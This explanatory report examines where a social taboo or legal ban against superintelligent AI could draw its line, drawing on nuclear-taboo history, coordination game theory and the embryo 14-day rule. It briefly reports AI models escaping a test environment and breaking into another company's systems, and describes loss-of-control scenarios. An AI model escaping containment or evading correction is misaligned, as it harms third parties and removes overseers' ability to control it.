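# Where a taboo against superintelligence could draw its line

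## What would a line against superintelligence be for?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The companies working towards it still describe it as a future technology. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills that would make building it a crime. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the American bill, which sets penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which the government does not support, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Neither bill has become law.

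The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, went further and passed a ban in November 2026. Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote it, concedes in Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) that the city cannot enforce it at present, because experts disagree about where the threshold lies. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared the ordinance to one against drugs that are "too strong". "How will we know?" he asked. Rollo thinks superintelligence would appear once AI does essentially all the work of training AI, which he expects soon, while Indiana Public Media counts Cate among the experts who think it is already here.

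Critics of the national bills share a worry about how superintelligence is defined. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that there is no technical, scientific or legal definition by which anyone could determine that a company had built it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the American bill would ban.

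Rollo says enforcement was never really the point, an unusual position for a legislator. A fine of $2,500 a day would mean nothing to OpenAI, he says. He wants hundreds of cities to declare the same thing prohibited, until lawmakers at higher levels of government have to take the matter seriously.

### Law and stigma

Rollo is trying to start a norm. A norm is a shared standard of right and wrong conduct for people in a given role, whether or not a statute enforces it. Stigma is the disgrace attached to an actor or activity that violates a norm. A taboo is an extreme norm, a prohibition people have absorbed so thoroughly that they hardly consider breaking it, and they condemn anyone who does, whatever the benefit.

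The best-known modern example is the taboo against using nuclear weapons, whose origins the political scientist Nina Tannenwald traced in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005). In the 1950s, senior American officials expected the bomb to become just another weapon. Half a century later, Tannenwald wrote that battlefield uses some of them had thought plausible were practically unthinkable. In her account, the taboo is leaders' belief that using the weapon is something one does not do. Decades of non-use are not enough to show that a taboo exists, because fear of retaliation could also explain them.

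Tannenwald also calls this a "bright line" norm, because anyone who crosses from non-use to use is immediately in a new world. In the plainer sense that matters more for AI, a bright line is a boundary that all observers can see in the same place, so whether someone has crossed it is a matter of fact, not judgement.

A law can work without a precise line. Under the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, a developer commits an offence by acting with "reckless disregard" to the risk of developing superintelligence. That means running a substantial risk, and either failing to consider it properly or going ahead where a "reasonable person" with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped. The court must also consider the developer's precautions, how foreseeable the risk was, and any failure to act on warnings or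 test results. This test doesn't need to mark a point on a scale, because a court will hear the evidence and decide, and its decision binds people who disagree with it.

Legislators can also move a legal line when they dislike where it falls. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quoted a definition that required AI to exceed human performance across most domains. The same chatbot could easily fall under one definition and not the other. A court would apply whichever one Congress had enacted.

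Stigma works when many people who have never met, including engineers, investors, voters and foreign ministry officials, independently reach the same verdict on what a developer has done, because no authority decides for them. Suppose a company releases a new model that half of observers consider superintelligent and the rest consider a better office assistant. The company denies that the model is superintelligent, and its customers have a respectable reason to believe it. Anyone inclined to condemn the company can see that many others will not join in, so it is not disgraced. A stigmatised line would therefore have to be something like what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a solution on which people converge without agreeing it in advance because each expects the others to find it obvious.

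Law and taboo can differ greatly. In 1996 the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons "generally" unlawful, but could not say definitively whether a state might use them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake. This left the law unclear in the very situation where a desperate government would look for an exception. According to Tannenwald, the taboo covers all nuclear weapons, including small ones. She also thinks that law and taboo reinforce each other, since every treaty adds a forum in which a government would have to defend a decision to use the bomb. Rollo hopes his quilt of cities will have a similar effect.

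The nuclear taboo covers only the use of the weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep theirs pending disarmament. Campaigners against superintelligence, by contrast, want to prohibit building it, because they think it would endanger everyone as soon as it existed.

### Models, compute and control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Because the term is relative, this year's frontier models will soon be ordinary.

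Developers make such a model by training it: computers adjust the model's internal numbers, over and over, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes. The American bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains, generally means systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations. A computing centre that performed a billion billion operations every second would need about 116 days to get through that many. An earlier Senate bill set its bar for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10^26, according to the unofficial summary on Congress Docket. Either figure measures what goes into a model. The ability that comes out depends on data and methods as well, and two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal. (The word "compute"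 alone often means the capacity of the available chips, and ControlAI's draft uses it in that sense.)

Writers define superintelligence by ability, but they differ on how much ability it requires. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes the threshold used by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, in Common Dreams, requires that the AI far surpass the best human minds in virtually all domains and also improve itself. A system could meet the first description but not the second. The term may also now mean nothing more than AI in US government usage, because President Trump announced in September 2026 that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence"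 with "super intelligence".

Loss of control concerns who directs an AI system, regardless of how capable it is. Researchers use the phrase for situations in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot correct or stop them. It comes in degrees. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts a containment failure that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the extreme case that ControlAI's Andrea Miotti describes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, autonomous swarms that no human can control could overpower governments. Miotti includes loss of control in his definition of superintelligence, whereas the Future of Life Institute's definition leaves open whether great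 ability brings loss of control with it.

### The case for a ban and the case against

People who want a ban mostly answer yes to that question, or think the odds are too bad to test. They argue that nobody knows how to control a system much more able than its makers, and that a serious mistake might leave no one able to correct it. Some of them work in the industry. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told supporters of the American bill that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Miotti adds that slowing down would not remove the threat, and that a superintelligence built in any country would endanger every country.

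Supporters also argue that a ban would sacrifice little. Several signatories whom Hardin quotes want AI tools for medicine, science and energy to go ahead, and think those benefits don't require superintelligence. They may be right, but only if someone can separate the tools from superintelligence. A ban drawn too broadly would restrict the tools as well.

Some opponents deny the danger itself. An essay in the magazine Persuasion, a reply to Miotti, disputes that intelligence can be measured and compared between machines and people. It also disputes that self-improvement could run away, arguing that virtually all real processes reach a steady state. It adds that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design the vaccine, so a ban could prevent both. Raus would have the authorities enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft when AI is involved, and amend them where they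 fall short, without restricting capability. He also doubts that China would abide by a ban.

If nobody can measure intelligence, a prohibition defined by intelligence is hard to apply even if every warning about extinction is correct. ControlAI's draft avoids this problem by defining superintelligence by what a system could do to the armed forces, the police, the intelligence services and the government, with no mention of how clever it is. The steady-state argument is a weaker objection, because even if improvement levels off, it could do so far above human ability.

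Raus's preference for punishing conduct resembles the traditional military view that a weapon is morally neutral and everything depends on its use. Tannenwald describes how this view long competed with, and eventually lost to, the view that nuclear weapons are unacceptable however one uses them. The neutral view is stronger for AI, which has far more civilian uses than a bomb. Supporters of a ban would reply that punishment comes after the harm, and that the harm they fear might leave no courts to impose it.

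### Five tests for a line

Someone can accept the danger and still not know where the prohibition should begin. Candidates include superintelligence itself, loss of human control, AI that builds better AI, AI that copies itself or escapes, and a ceiling on training compute. The five tests below are a reading aid assembled for this report. They don't come from any single author, and readers might reasonably weight them differently.

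1. Observers can agree where the line is. Engineers at rival companies and officials in rival states should give the same answer about the same system. Rollo and Cate could not manage this within one town.

2. People can see the line before anyone crosses it. A government that is about to use a nuclear weapon knows what it is about to do. A developer may find out what a model can do only after training it, and if crossing the line is itself the disaster, hindsight is no help.

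3. Crossing it looks wrong to ordinary people. At the core of the nuclear taboo Tannenwald finds the intuition that it is wrong to kill the innocent. It is hard to imagine a crowd marching against the twenty-sixth digit of an operation count.

4. Outsiders can check compliance. States and companies that hold back will want to know whether their rivals are doing the same. A nuclear explosion is difficult to hide, whereas a training run takes place inside a building full of computers that may be doing something else entirely.

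5. The line stays in place as technology changes. Smaller and less destructive nuclear weapons repeatedly put pressure on the boundary between nuclear and conventional arms, and governments and campaigners had to keep defending it. With AI the pressure is constant, since better methods can draw the same ability from less compute. The American bill would have an official adjust its compute threshold every year. That is sensible in a statute, but a taboo that moved every year would have trouble becoming second nature to anybody.

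A law can fail some of these tests and still work. Parking rules work without public revulsion, and courts can impose an answer where observers disagree. A taboo has no such substitutes, and the tests often conflict. An exact number is easy to agree on but provokes little feeling, and the outcomes that frighten people most may become visible only when it is too late to stop them.

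## Why might a taboo need a clear line?

Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't talk. For *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two hadn't agreed on a place or time. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station is no better for meeting than many other places, but it was the focal point, the place each person expected the other to choose.

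He thought that enemies in a limited war have much the same problem. Both may want to keep the war from growing, but they can't negotiate freely, so they need a limit that each can recognise without discussion. Poison gas was one of his examples. Two armies can settle on "no gas" without talking, but "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom, which they would be unlikely to answer the same way separately. Each side might even prefer a little gas to none and still settle on none, because zero is the only amount it can count on the other to choose.

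Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), gives an odder example from the Korean War. American aircraft never bombed air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. Chinese pilots flying from Manchuria therefore touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. This made no difference to the raids, but it kept both sides within a limit based on a border that everyone could find on a map.

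Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because their destructive power overlaps with that of conventional weapons. By the end of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, engineers could make nuclear weapons with less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners thought the taboo should apply only to weapons of the size used on Hiroshima, but it came to cover the smaller ones too.

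Schelling had heard two answers to what could be so wrong with using a small nuclear weapon. Some people felt that anybody who needed to ask wouldn't understand the answer. Others argued that once an army has used a small one, no larger size stands out as the place to stop, so the only dependable limit is to use none. People sometimes compared this to a recovering alcoholic having one little drink. The second argument doesn't depend on a small nuclear weapon being any worse than a big conventional bomb.

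### The attempt to make the bomb ordinary

The American government spent much of the 1950s trying to erase the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. In February 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, told the National Security Council that it should "break down this false distinction". In October he said that "somehow or other" they had to remove the taboo. A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy document under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons as available as other munitions. In March 1955 he said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

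Schelling read these statements as exhortation. He thought an unspoken convention can be harder to abolish than a written one, because it exists in people's minds and nobody can tear it up. Dulles seems to have understood this and looked for a first use that would make later uses easier. In 1954 he and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed using atomic bombs to rescue the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. The historian McGeorge Bundy, on whom Schelling relies here, suggests that they also wanted to make such bombs internationally acceptable. The crisis over Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast, might have offered Dulles an even better chance, because the targets would have been Chinese troops at sea or on beaches empty of civilians. But China didn't attack, and the taboo survived those years partly through luck.

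By 1964 the official view had reversed. President Lyndon Johnson declared that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", and spoke of nineteen "peril-filled" years in which no nation had used one. Schelling was struck that Johnson counted the years. Johnson treated the record of restraint as something valuable that a single use would destroy, whatever the size of the bomb.

On this reasoning, the mildest nuclear explosions threaten the line most. The neutron bomb was a small weapon designed to kill with radiation and produce comparatively little blast. Its critics feared that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use an ordinary nuclear weapon, and that each use would make the next, larger one easier. The Carter administration did not put it into production. Opponents of "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers had proposed for digging canals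 and harbours, also worried that the world would get used to them. A plan in the 1970s proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss it unanimously and without argument, as if the objection were obvious.

Schelling approved of the line these people were protecting, but to keep it simple they were turning down possible benefits, including, in the neutron bomb's case, possibly a less destructive weapon. Anyone who wants a comparable line for AI will have to turn down attractive exceptions too.

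### Beliefs about beliefs

In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines*, the political scientist Barry O'Neill asked why governments would seek prestige by acquiring a weapon that nobody may use. He compared them to a society that abhors cannibalism but keeps manufacturing large cauldrons. His answer was that the public line between nuclear and non-nuclear explosions supports both the prestige and the taboo. The line is clear because, in practice, no weapon is semi-nuclear.

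O'Neill's definition of prestige explains why a clear line matters. A country has quality if it is accomplished, reputation if other countries think it is, and prestige if each of them believes the others consider it accomplished. When an achievement comes in degrees, as literacy and democracy do, guesses about what others think become vague, but a sharp threshold makes them firm. O'Neill searched historical studies and found that countries had gained prestige from aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines, supersonic airliners and space programmes, often at great expense and for little practical benefit.

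Stigma depends on the same layer of belief, because few people want to condemn a company alone. But O'Neill's account also implies that campaigners who draw a line clear enough to disgrace whoever crosses it may make crossing it first an achievement. He warned that putting pressure on North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes could raise the prestige of defying it. A company that announced the world's first superintelligence might attract some admirers as well as condemnation.

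Philosophers and economists use "common knowledge" for the strongest form of shared belief, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that she alone knows. When one of them says it aloud, they all learn that the others know it too.

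Dalkiran, Hoffman and colleagues (2012), in *Common Knowledge and State-Dependent Equilibria*, worked out how much that difference matters when each person wants to do what the others do. Suppose people normally behave in one way, such as trading with a company, and would like to behave differently once something has happened. A pattern in which they do switch is called a state-dependent equilibrium if nobody gains by departing from it alone.

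They proved that such a pattern can exist if and only if the change is close to being common knowledge. This means each person believes with probability at least *p* that the change has happened, that the others believe this with at least the same probability, and so on. The payoffs determine *p*, which is higher when switching alone does more harm to the person who switches.

Their example for large groups is an academic star whose first paper turns out to be empty. Most of his colleagues can tell, and each has a good private estimate of how many others can tell, but nobody wants to be the only one who snubs him. Under fairly mild conditions on the payoffs, they can't sustain a rule of snubbing him once enough people have noticed, however small the errors in their estimates. They could sustain the rule if everybody could see exactly how many had noticed.

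### A line at 100 and a score of 103

The same difficulty arises when people try to punish according to a quantity that varies by degrees. Suppose two governments have agreed to sanction any developer whose model scores above 100 on a test of dangerous abilities. Each runs the test separately, with an error equally likely to be anything up to 5 points either way, and must decide whether to impose sanctions without comparing results. The model's true score is 103, which is over the line.

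Neither government wants to impose sanctions alone. *Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) gives payoffs that fit this situation. A government gets 4 if both sanction or neither does, 0 if it sanctions alone, and 2 if only the other does. A government therefore does better by sanctioning only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to join in.

Take a government whose own reading is *x*, somewhere between 100 and 110, and which had no idea of the score beforehand. A formula that Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues, in *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, derive for this kind of error gives the chance that the other government's reading is also above 100:

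1 − (110 − *x*)² ÷ 200

At a reading of 103, the chance that the developer has crossed the line is 75.5%, which is enough for a government to impose sanctions. At 101 the chance is 59.5%, so the government holds back even though it thinks the developer has probably crossed the line. The chance reaches the required two-thirds at a reading of about 101.8, so in practice sanctions start there rather than at 100.

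The other government can make the same calculation. Once it realises that its partner will ignore any reading below 101.8, it needs a higher reading of its own before it can expect its partner to join it, and the partner can work that out too. The table shows this reasoning for a true score of 103, which can produce readings from 98 to 108.

| Steps of reasoning | Lowest reading that leads to sanctions | Chance that a given government sanctions |
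|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 80% |
| 1 | 101.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 103.7 | 43% |
| 3 | 105.5 | 25% |
| 4 | 107.3 | 7% |
| 5 | 109.2 | 0% |

After two steps, a government with a perfectly accurate reading of 103 does nothing. After five, no reading it could get of that developer would make it act. The cutoff keeps rising, so eventually the agreement wouldn't catch even a developer who scored 150. If a government lost little by sanctioning alone, and so needed less than an even chance that the other would join it, the cutoff would fall instead, until both governments punished everybody and the punishment would mean nothing.

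Better tests don't solve the problem. Cutting the error to half a point makes each step a tenth as long, but the reasoning still doesn't stop at any step. Governments also don't need to follow five rounds of this reasoning for the threshold to drift. Hoffman and colleagues ran simulations in which successful strategies simply spread through a population, with a little random experimenting. The average threshold drifted in the same way, until everyone either always punished or never did.

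Suppose instead of a score, the governments watch for an event that either happens or doesn't. It happens in one case out of five, and each government mistakes what it sees one time in twenty. A government that detects the event can be 79% sure that the other has detected it too. If it detects nothing, the chance that the other has is only about 6%. There are no readings in between that would leave a government close to indecision. The required two-thirds lies well between these two figures, so the agreement holds.

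But a yes-or-no line isn't enough on its own. If the event happens in only one case in a hundred and the error rate stays the same, most alarms are false. By the same formula, the chance that the other government has also detected the event is then about 19%, and the agreement fails. Building a superintelligence would presumably be a rare event, so private detection with a few mistakes would be a poor basis for a taboo. The problem goes away if everyone can see the event and see that others have seen it, as with a nuclear explosion over a battlefield.

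Hoffman and colleagues list several conditions under which a numerical threshold can still hold. Observers might commit themselves in advance, or they might have reasons to act whether or not others join them, such as an investor who avoids reckless developers to protect his own money. A coarse scale also helps. With ten possible scores and errors of at most one step, a threshold can hold whenever the chance observers require that others will join them lies between one-third and two-thirds.

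The simplest remedy is for everyone to see the same reading. If a tester whom both governments accepted published a score of 103, neither would have to guess what the other had measured, and a line at 100 could work as well as any event. Real governments can also talk to each other, although Hoffman and colleagues suspect that conflicts of interest would get in the way. The theory therefore allows for a numerical line, but only with a measurement that nearly everyone sees and trusts, which a public event doesn't need.

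### Did the line cause the restraint?

All this shows how a clear line could sustain a taboo, but not that one did. The nuclear case has other explanations, and over the past decade or so political scientists have tried to distinguish between them by surveying the public. Goddard and Larkin (2025) review the results in *Nuclear Shibboleths*.

In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment in which Americans considered a hypothetical nuclear strike on al-Qaeda. The researchers found little sign that moral rules against nuclear weapons held people back, and concluded that respondents cared mainly about consequences. Sagan and Valentino followed this in 2017 with an experiment about an imagined war against Iran. The number of military deaths stayed the same across versions. In one version a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, as many as the conventional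 attack in the comparison group, and in another it would kill two million.

These studies found that people prefer conventional weapons, all else being equal, but will support nuclear ones that work better. Support for the nuclear option falls as the civilian toll rises. Later surveys found much the same in Britain, France and Israel. Many respondents, then, give some weight to the line between nuclear and conventional weapons but will support crossing it for a more effective weapon.

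Other experiments found more support for the nuclear taboo. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran study with additional questions about ethics and law, and found that rules against targeting civilians did constrain opinion. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion over an unpopulated area. The Russian result is stronger evidence for a theory about lines, because concern for casualties can't easily explain it.

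These surveys also measure private conviction, whereas the theory depends on what people expect of each other. A respondent doesn't have to wonder whether anyone else will join in, and faces no consequences for being alone. In the worked example, both governments were already convinced that crossing the line deserved punishment, and they failed because neither could rely on the other. A public with weak convictions might still keep a taboo going if everyone expected everyone else to be outraged, and a public with strong convictions might let it lapse if people lacked that expectation.

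Goddard and Larkin have a different complaint, which is that researchers have grouped several causes under just two headings, "rational" and "normative". Leaders with rational motives may hold back because a nuclear war would be so destructive, or because they believe an enemy's threat to retaliate. Those with normative motives may regard any nuclear weapon as out of bounds, or they may object to killing civilians in large numbers. For strategic weapons, these motives mostly lead to the same choice, so we can't tell from the record of non-use which of them made leaders hold back.

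Small, accurate nuclear weapons help distinguish between the possible motives for restraint. According to estimates that Goddard and Larkin cite, an American attack on China's missile silos with older, less accurate warheads would kill three to four million people, while one with low-yield precision weapons might kill as few as 700. Such weapons should weaken restraint if it rests on horror at the destruction or concern for civilians, but they should make no difference if it rests on the line itself. Goddard and Larkin add that people argue about norms and don't merely obey them. They explain in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (Larkin and Goddard, 2025) that someone could defend a small nuclear strike on moral grounds because it would kill fewer people than conventional fighting. When asked how the new weapons will affect non-use, Goddard replied that nobody knows.

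A clear line cannot have been enough to create the nuclear taboo. The physical difference between nuclear and conventional explosions was as sharp in 1945 as it is today, yet for a decade the United States, the leading nuclear power, called the distinction false. Tannenwald objects to treating the line as a natural focal point, because what people find obvious depends on their politics and history. In her account, a grassroots movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons did much to establish the line, despite steady resistance from the US government. The strategic stalemate between the superpowers began to contribute only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared.

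But the line probably did help decide how much the taboo covered. Revulsion at Hiroshima could have attached only to bombs as large as the one dropped there, leaving smaller ones in ordinary use, as some planners wanted. The best evidence that clarity mattered is that opponents of the neutron bomb and of peaceful nuclear explosions argued explicitly that these would blur the line, and won. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the neutron bomb also had an ugly reputation as a weapon that killed people and spared buildings, which may have hurt it as much as any argument about thresholds.

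O'Neill offers a comparison from the Second World War, when an initially strong norm against bombing civilians soon broke down. He blames the lack of a clear line between bombing a factory and bombing the houses around it, which left neither side an obvious place to stop. This fits the theory well, but it's a single comparison between two norms that differed in many other ways. Both sides also came to believe that bombing cities would help them win.

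## Can a clear line hold on a gradual scale of useful technology?

Progress in AI rarely involves a public event that could serve as a good line. Developers release models that are each a little better at programming than the last, and people find uses for each one. Critics of a taboo therefore have two strong objections: no small step in ability seems bad enough to forbid, and the abilities that frighten people are often the ones that could help them.

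### The heap and the vaccine

Philosophers call the objection about small steps a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that no amount of sand could ever be a heap. For AI, imagine a long row of models, each very slightly more capable than the one before. The argument has two premises:

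1. The first model, an ordinary chatbot, is acceptable.
2. If a model is acceptable, so is the next one, because so small a difference can't turn an acceptable thing into a forbidden one.

Anyone who applies the second premise often enough must conclude that the last model, a superintelligence, is acceptable too. The argument also works in reverse, so someone who starts by forbidding the last model and agrees that tiny differences don't matter ends up forbidding the chatbot. To avoid both conclusions, a campaigner has to say that somewhere in the row an acceptable model stands next to a forbidden one. She can't say where, and she can't explain to an engineer why his model is banned when a rival's nearly identical one is allowed.

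The dual-use objection, that the same thing serves both harmful and beneficial purposes, would apply even if AI improved in great leaps. The critic who answered Miotti in Persuasion extends the point beyond viruses and vaccines to asteroid strikes, climate change, and the collapse of power grids and supply chains. He would like a clear international statement that using AI to design deadly viruses is unacceptable, but he would not ban the ability itself. On this view, people who die of something the forbidden system would have prevented are victims of the ban, and they count even though nobody will ever be able to identify them.

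### Arbitrary lines that work

Small steps can add up to a large risk. If each step carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an irreversible disaster, no single step seems worth opposing, but the chance of disaster over a thousand steps is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has a thousand settings above zero. Each week he can earn $10,000 by turning it up one setting, a change too small to feel, but he can never turn it down. Each turn seems worthwhile, but he ends up in such agony that he would give back all the money to return to zero. Quinn thought the man should pick a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more turn would seem worthwhile when he got there.

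That advice suits one man with one dial, but rival AI developers also need to know where the others will stop. Defenders of a line concede that the line itself may be arbitrary, but say it will still work if everyone expects others to apply it. People don't acquire political judgement on the day they turn eighteen, yet an election official turns away a voter who is one day too young because otherwise he would have no good reason to refuse one who is two days too young. Schelling noticed something similar in American aid to Israel, where sending a single company of infantry would have looked like deeper involvement in a war than sending $5 billion worth of fuel and ammunition.

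But a voting age is easy to apply, even though its placement is arbitrary. Legislators could have chosen seventeen instead of eighteen, but a birth certificate would still show who had reached it. A line on AI capability would be both arbitrary in its placement and hard to apply, because observers could disagree about which models had crossed it. The reply to the sorites argument doesn't address that disagreement, only the arbitrary placement.

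### Fourteen days

Embryo research is a good test of that reply, because an embryo develops continuously and studying it may help patients. Almost every country that specifically permits such research has some version of a rule against growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, according to Chan's *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (2018).

The 14-day limit on embryo research first appeared in an American government report in 1979, the year after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984. At about day 15 a band of cells called the primitive streak forms. Until then an embryo can still become twins, so one could argue that it was not yet a definite individual to protect. The committee also considered when an embryo might begin to feel pain. It did not claim that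 an embryo suddenly acquires moral status at 14 days, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) makes clear.

Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, traces the choice of the streak to a committee meeting on 9 November 1983. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, Warnock wanted the rule to give a number of days instead of a stage of development, so that people could apply and monitor it consistently. Parliament used both in the 1990 law, which forbids keeping an embryo after the streak appears and, as the Nuffield Council explains, treats the streak as having appeared no later than the end of day 14. In an interview excerpted by BioEdge, Warnock called the definite cut-off "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament".

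A critic in the Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?* finds an embryo's ability to split into twins an odd basis for the rule, since no embryo kept for research could become a person anyway. He says many people he meets assume that the primitive streak is the beginning of the nervous system, which starts to form a few days later. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* defends the 14-day limit as a reasoned choice. Either way, people seem able to support a limit while misremembering the reason for it, so a taboo against superintelligence might also outlast the arguments that created it.

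At first the 14-day rule on embryo research did not restrict scientists, because they couldn't keep embryos alive beyond five or six days. It was first tested in 2016, when teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for up to two weeks. Both stopped before the limit. British law bound the Cambridge team, but the Rockefeller team stopped voluntarily. According to the Baker Institute (2022), the United States has no explicit regulation of this kind, and its scientists keep to the limit as part of an international consensus.

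The consensus then began to loosen. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many scientists follow, withdrew its endorsement of the 14-day rule, as *Comparison of the 2021 International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines* records. The society favoured reviewing longer experiments case by case. Scientists did not openly rush past day 14. Three years later, *The beginning of becoming a human* reported that every published experiment of this kind specified when the researchers had stopped. This evidence covers only open science, since anyone who continued in secret would probably not have published.

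Most of the pressure has been to extend the time limit on human embryo research. The Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended 28 days, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, recommends the same limit, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The 28-day limit has a practical basis, because from about that point scientists can study tissue donated after miscarriages and terminations. The limit in British law is still 14 days, although the Nuffield Council is reviewing it.

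Opponents of extending the rule fear that each extension would make the next harder to resist. Chan has instead compared the rule to a fence, where society can stop, look at what has changed, and decide whether to go further. This is a sensible approach to embryos, because an experiment that ran to day 15 would break the rule without doing irreparable damage. People who fear superintelligence, however, don't expect a chance to reconsider after someone has built it.

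Scientists can also now get around the rule without changing the day limit, by growing embryo-like structures from stem cells. In Britain, these structures fall outside the rules for embryos. An AI limit could fail in the same way if someone built a new kind of system that its definition didn't cover, even if the number stayed the same.

### Kilotons and zero

Nuclear testing lets us compare a limit set at a number with a limit set at zero. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from how much the ground shook. The rock at the main Soviet site carried the shaking better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produced a stronger signal there. Officials in the Reagan administration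 accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought the Soviet tests were within the limit.

The two governments had foreseen some of this trouble and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after they had settled on better ways to measure each other's tests. The limit probably held, more or less, but it did not make testing shameful, and a 140-kiloton explosion was legal and fairly routine.

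The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. During the negotiations, some nuclear powers wanted to allow very small explosions but disagreed about how small, before they accepted a complete ban. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. Even so, in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea is known to have carried out a full nuclear test.

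Even a limit of zero is open to dispute, because the treaty doesn't define an explosion. The American government takes it to forbid any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, and since 2019 American officials have accused Russia of breaking this rule with experiments whose yields are too small for outsiders to detect reliably. Still, the dispute is now about tiny experiments rather than Hiroshima-sized bombs.

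The comparison favours a limit of zero, although the treaties differed in other ways and the Cold War had ended by 1996. Nobody wants to limit AI ability to zero. A rule could instead ban a particular activity entirely, such as letting AI systems copy themselves, but observers would have to be able to recognise that activity.

### Purpose and tear gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 answers the dual-use objection by banning a purpose rather than particular agents. Governments may not develop or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine laboratory can therefore keep anthrax bacteria that an army may not put in a bomb, and the ban covers newly invented agents without anyone having to add them to a list.

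But purpose is hard to see from outside, and the convention set up no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They evidently thought the programme was something to hide, so the ban carried some stigma, but not enough to stop them. Efforts to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

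A similar ban for AI would also miss the case that worries campaigners most. They expect companies to build superintelligence for medicine, profit and scientific prestige, and then lose control of it. A developer with good intentions would still be complying with the ban when it lost control.

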